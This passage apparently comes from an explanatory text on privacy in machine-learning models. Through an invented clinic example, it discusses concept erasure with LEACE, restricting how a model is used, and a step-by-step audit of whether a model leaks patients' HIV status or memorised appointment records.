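After LEACE, the representations would pass two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, but the method guarantees that result. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, less than the diagnosis alone would give. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still predict who had a tube, with an AUC of 0.771. A variant of LEACE, shown in the last column, equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. It restored most of the linear classifier's accuracy without measurably increasing this leak, but did not remove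 it.

### Limiting use instead of input

If erasure is incomplete and independence has serious drawbacks, an organisation can instead restrict what people do with the model. He et al. recommend access restrictions and data use agreements when attackers might use non-linear methods. The clinic could keep the weights on its own server, show receptionists only a list of patients to phone, record every query, and contractually forbid its software contractor from training any other classifier on the model.

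Limiting a model's outputs can put an easily calculated cap on what they reveal about a person. Suppose the list names 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients. In the worst case it includes all 20 patients with HIV, and someone who sees Ruth's name on it can conclude that her chance of having HIV is 20%, up from 2%. If the clinic instead showed a probability with six decimal places, the last digit could in principle reveal her status. The cap also depends on the clinic producing only one list. A receptionist who could change Ruth's details and run the model repeatedly could learn more each time.

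These limits suit harms that come from proxies because the clinic does not have to delete useful columns. A rule against using predictions to double-book patients protects Ruth even if the model can infer her status. But such limits can fail if people disobey them, if someone steals the weights, or if the clinic changes its policy. Deleting a record before training cannot fail in these ways.

### Testing a claim about a model

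Suppose the clinic and 49 similar ones train a model together on 50,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have HIV. They delete the HIV column and announce that "this model holds no person-level information". They have kept the records of another 50,000 patients, 1,000 of them with HIV, out of the training data. The figures in this example are invented.

1. **Name the fact and the people.** The announcement mentions neither, so nobody can test it as it stands. The auditors choose two facts. One is HIV status, which the model never received but might infer. The other is whether a patient missed an appointment, which the model did receive and might have memorised. They test both for patients inside and outside the training data.

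2. **Obtain true labels.** HIV status comes from medical records that the auditors keep away from the people who train the model. Patients with undiagnosed HIV count as not having it, so the test says nothing about inferences that a patient's own doctor has yet to make.

3. **Fix the baseline and the floor.** The auditors do this before they see any results. The imputation baseline is an attacker who has the permitted columns and 500 complete records of other people, but no model. The floor is a classifier that reads only department and pharmacy.

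4. **Compare people inside and outside the training data.** The auditors run every attack on both groups. A higher score for people inside suggests that the model remembers their records. An equal score above the baseline suggests that it has learned general relations that the attacker lacked.

5. **Use several probes and attacks.** The auditors train a linear and a non-linear probe on patients from neither group. They then attack the model through its predictions and, separately, through its neurons.

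6. **Report the most exposed people as well as the average.** The auditors list the 100 patients whom each attacker considers likeliest to have HIV and count how many really do. A random list of 100 would contain about two.

| Invented results | Inside the training data | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| *Right about HIV status, equal numbers with and without* | | |
| Floor: department and pharmacy only | 80% | 80% |
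| Linear probe | 81% | 81% |
| Non-linear probe | 88% | 87% |
| *Patients with HIV among the 100 likeliest* | | |
| Baseline: no model | 31 | 30 |
| Attacker with the model's predictions | 32 | 31 |
| Attacker with the model's neurons | 62 | 60 |

The two columns are nearly equal, so being in the training data made no measurable difference on average. Access to the model's predictions did not improve guesses over the baseline. Access to its neurons doubled the number of correct guesses, even for patients whose records the model never received. An attacker who stole the weights could therefore make many more correct guesses, and deleting any one patient's record would not prevent this.

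A few memorised records might not show up in averages, so the auditors also retrain the model without one patient at a time and measure how much that patient's predicted chance of missing an appointment changes. For 300 patients chosen at random, the change is never more than two percentage points, about the same as when they retrain on identical data. They then repeat the test for the 200 patients with the most unusual combinations of age, department and hour, including Ruth. The model gives her a 96% chance of missing her appointment with her record in the training data and 22% without it. An outsider who knows her details and sees 96%, where similar patients get about 20%, can infer that she missed an appointment, so the announcement is false for at least one person.

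7. **Test whether the information affects the outputs.** The auditors erase HIV status from every layer with LEACE, and the average predicted chance for patients with HIV falls from 24% to 19%. Erasing random directions leaves it at 24%. They then swap internal numbers between patients who have the same department, pharmacy and hour but differ in HIV status, and the predictions barely move. The model seems to respond to the department and pharmacy, not to a separate estimate of HIV status. Patients with HIV are still more likely to get a phone call.

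8. **State what a null result excludes.** The probe scores rest on 2,000 patients in each group. They rule out an average advantage for attacks on people inside the training data of more than about three percentage points, but not a smaller one. Finding no exposed patient among 300 random ones is compatible with up to 1% of patients being exposed, which would be 500 people. The results also cover only these two facts and these attacks. A stronger attack could expose more. A differential privacy guarantee would limit what even future attacks could learn from any one record, but it would not stop the attack through the neurons.

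The auditors' findings support a narrower announcement than the original: "We did not give the model anyone's HIV status. In our tests, its predictions revealed no more about HIV than an outsider could guess from a patient's other details. Its internal numbers reveal more, so we do not share them. We found one patient whose missed appointment someone could infer from the model, and we are retraining it without her record." The clinic would then have to search for exposed patients again in the new model, because removing Ruth could leave someone else as the only patient of their kind.
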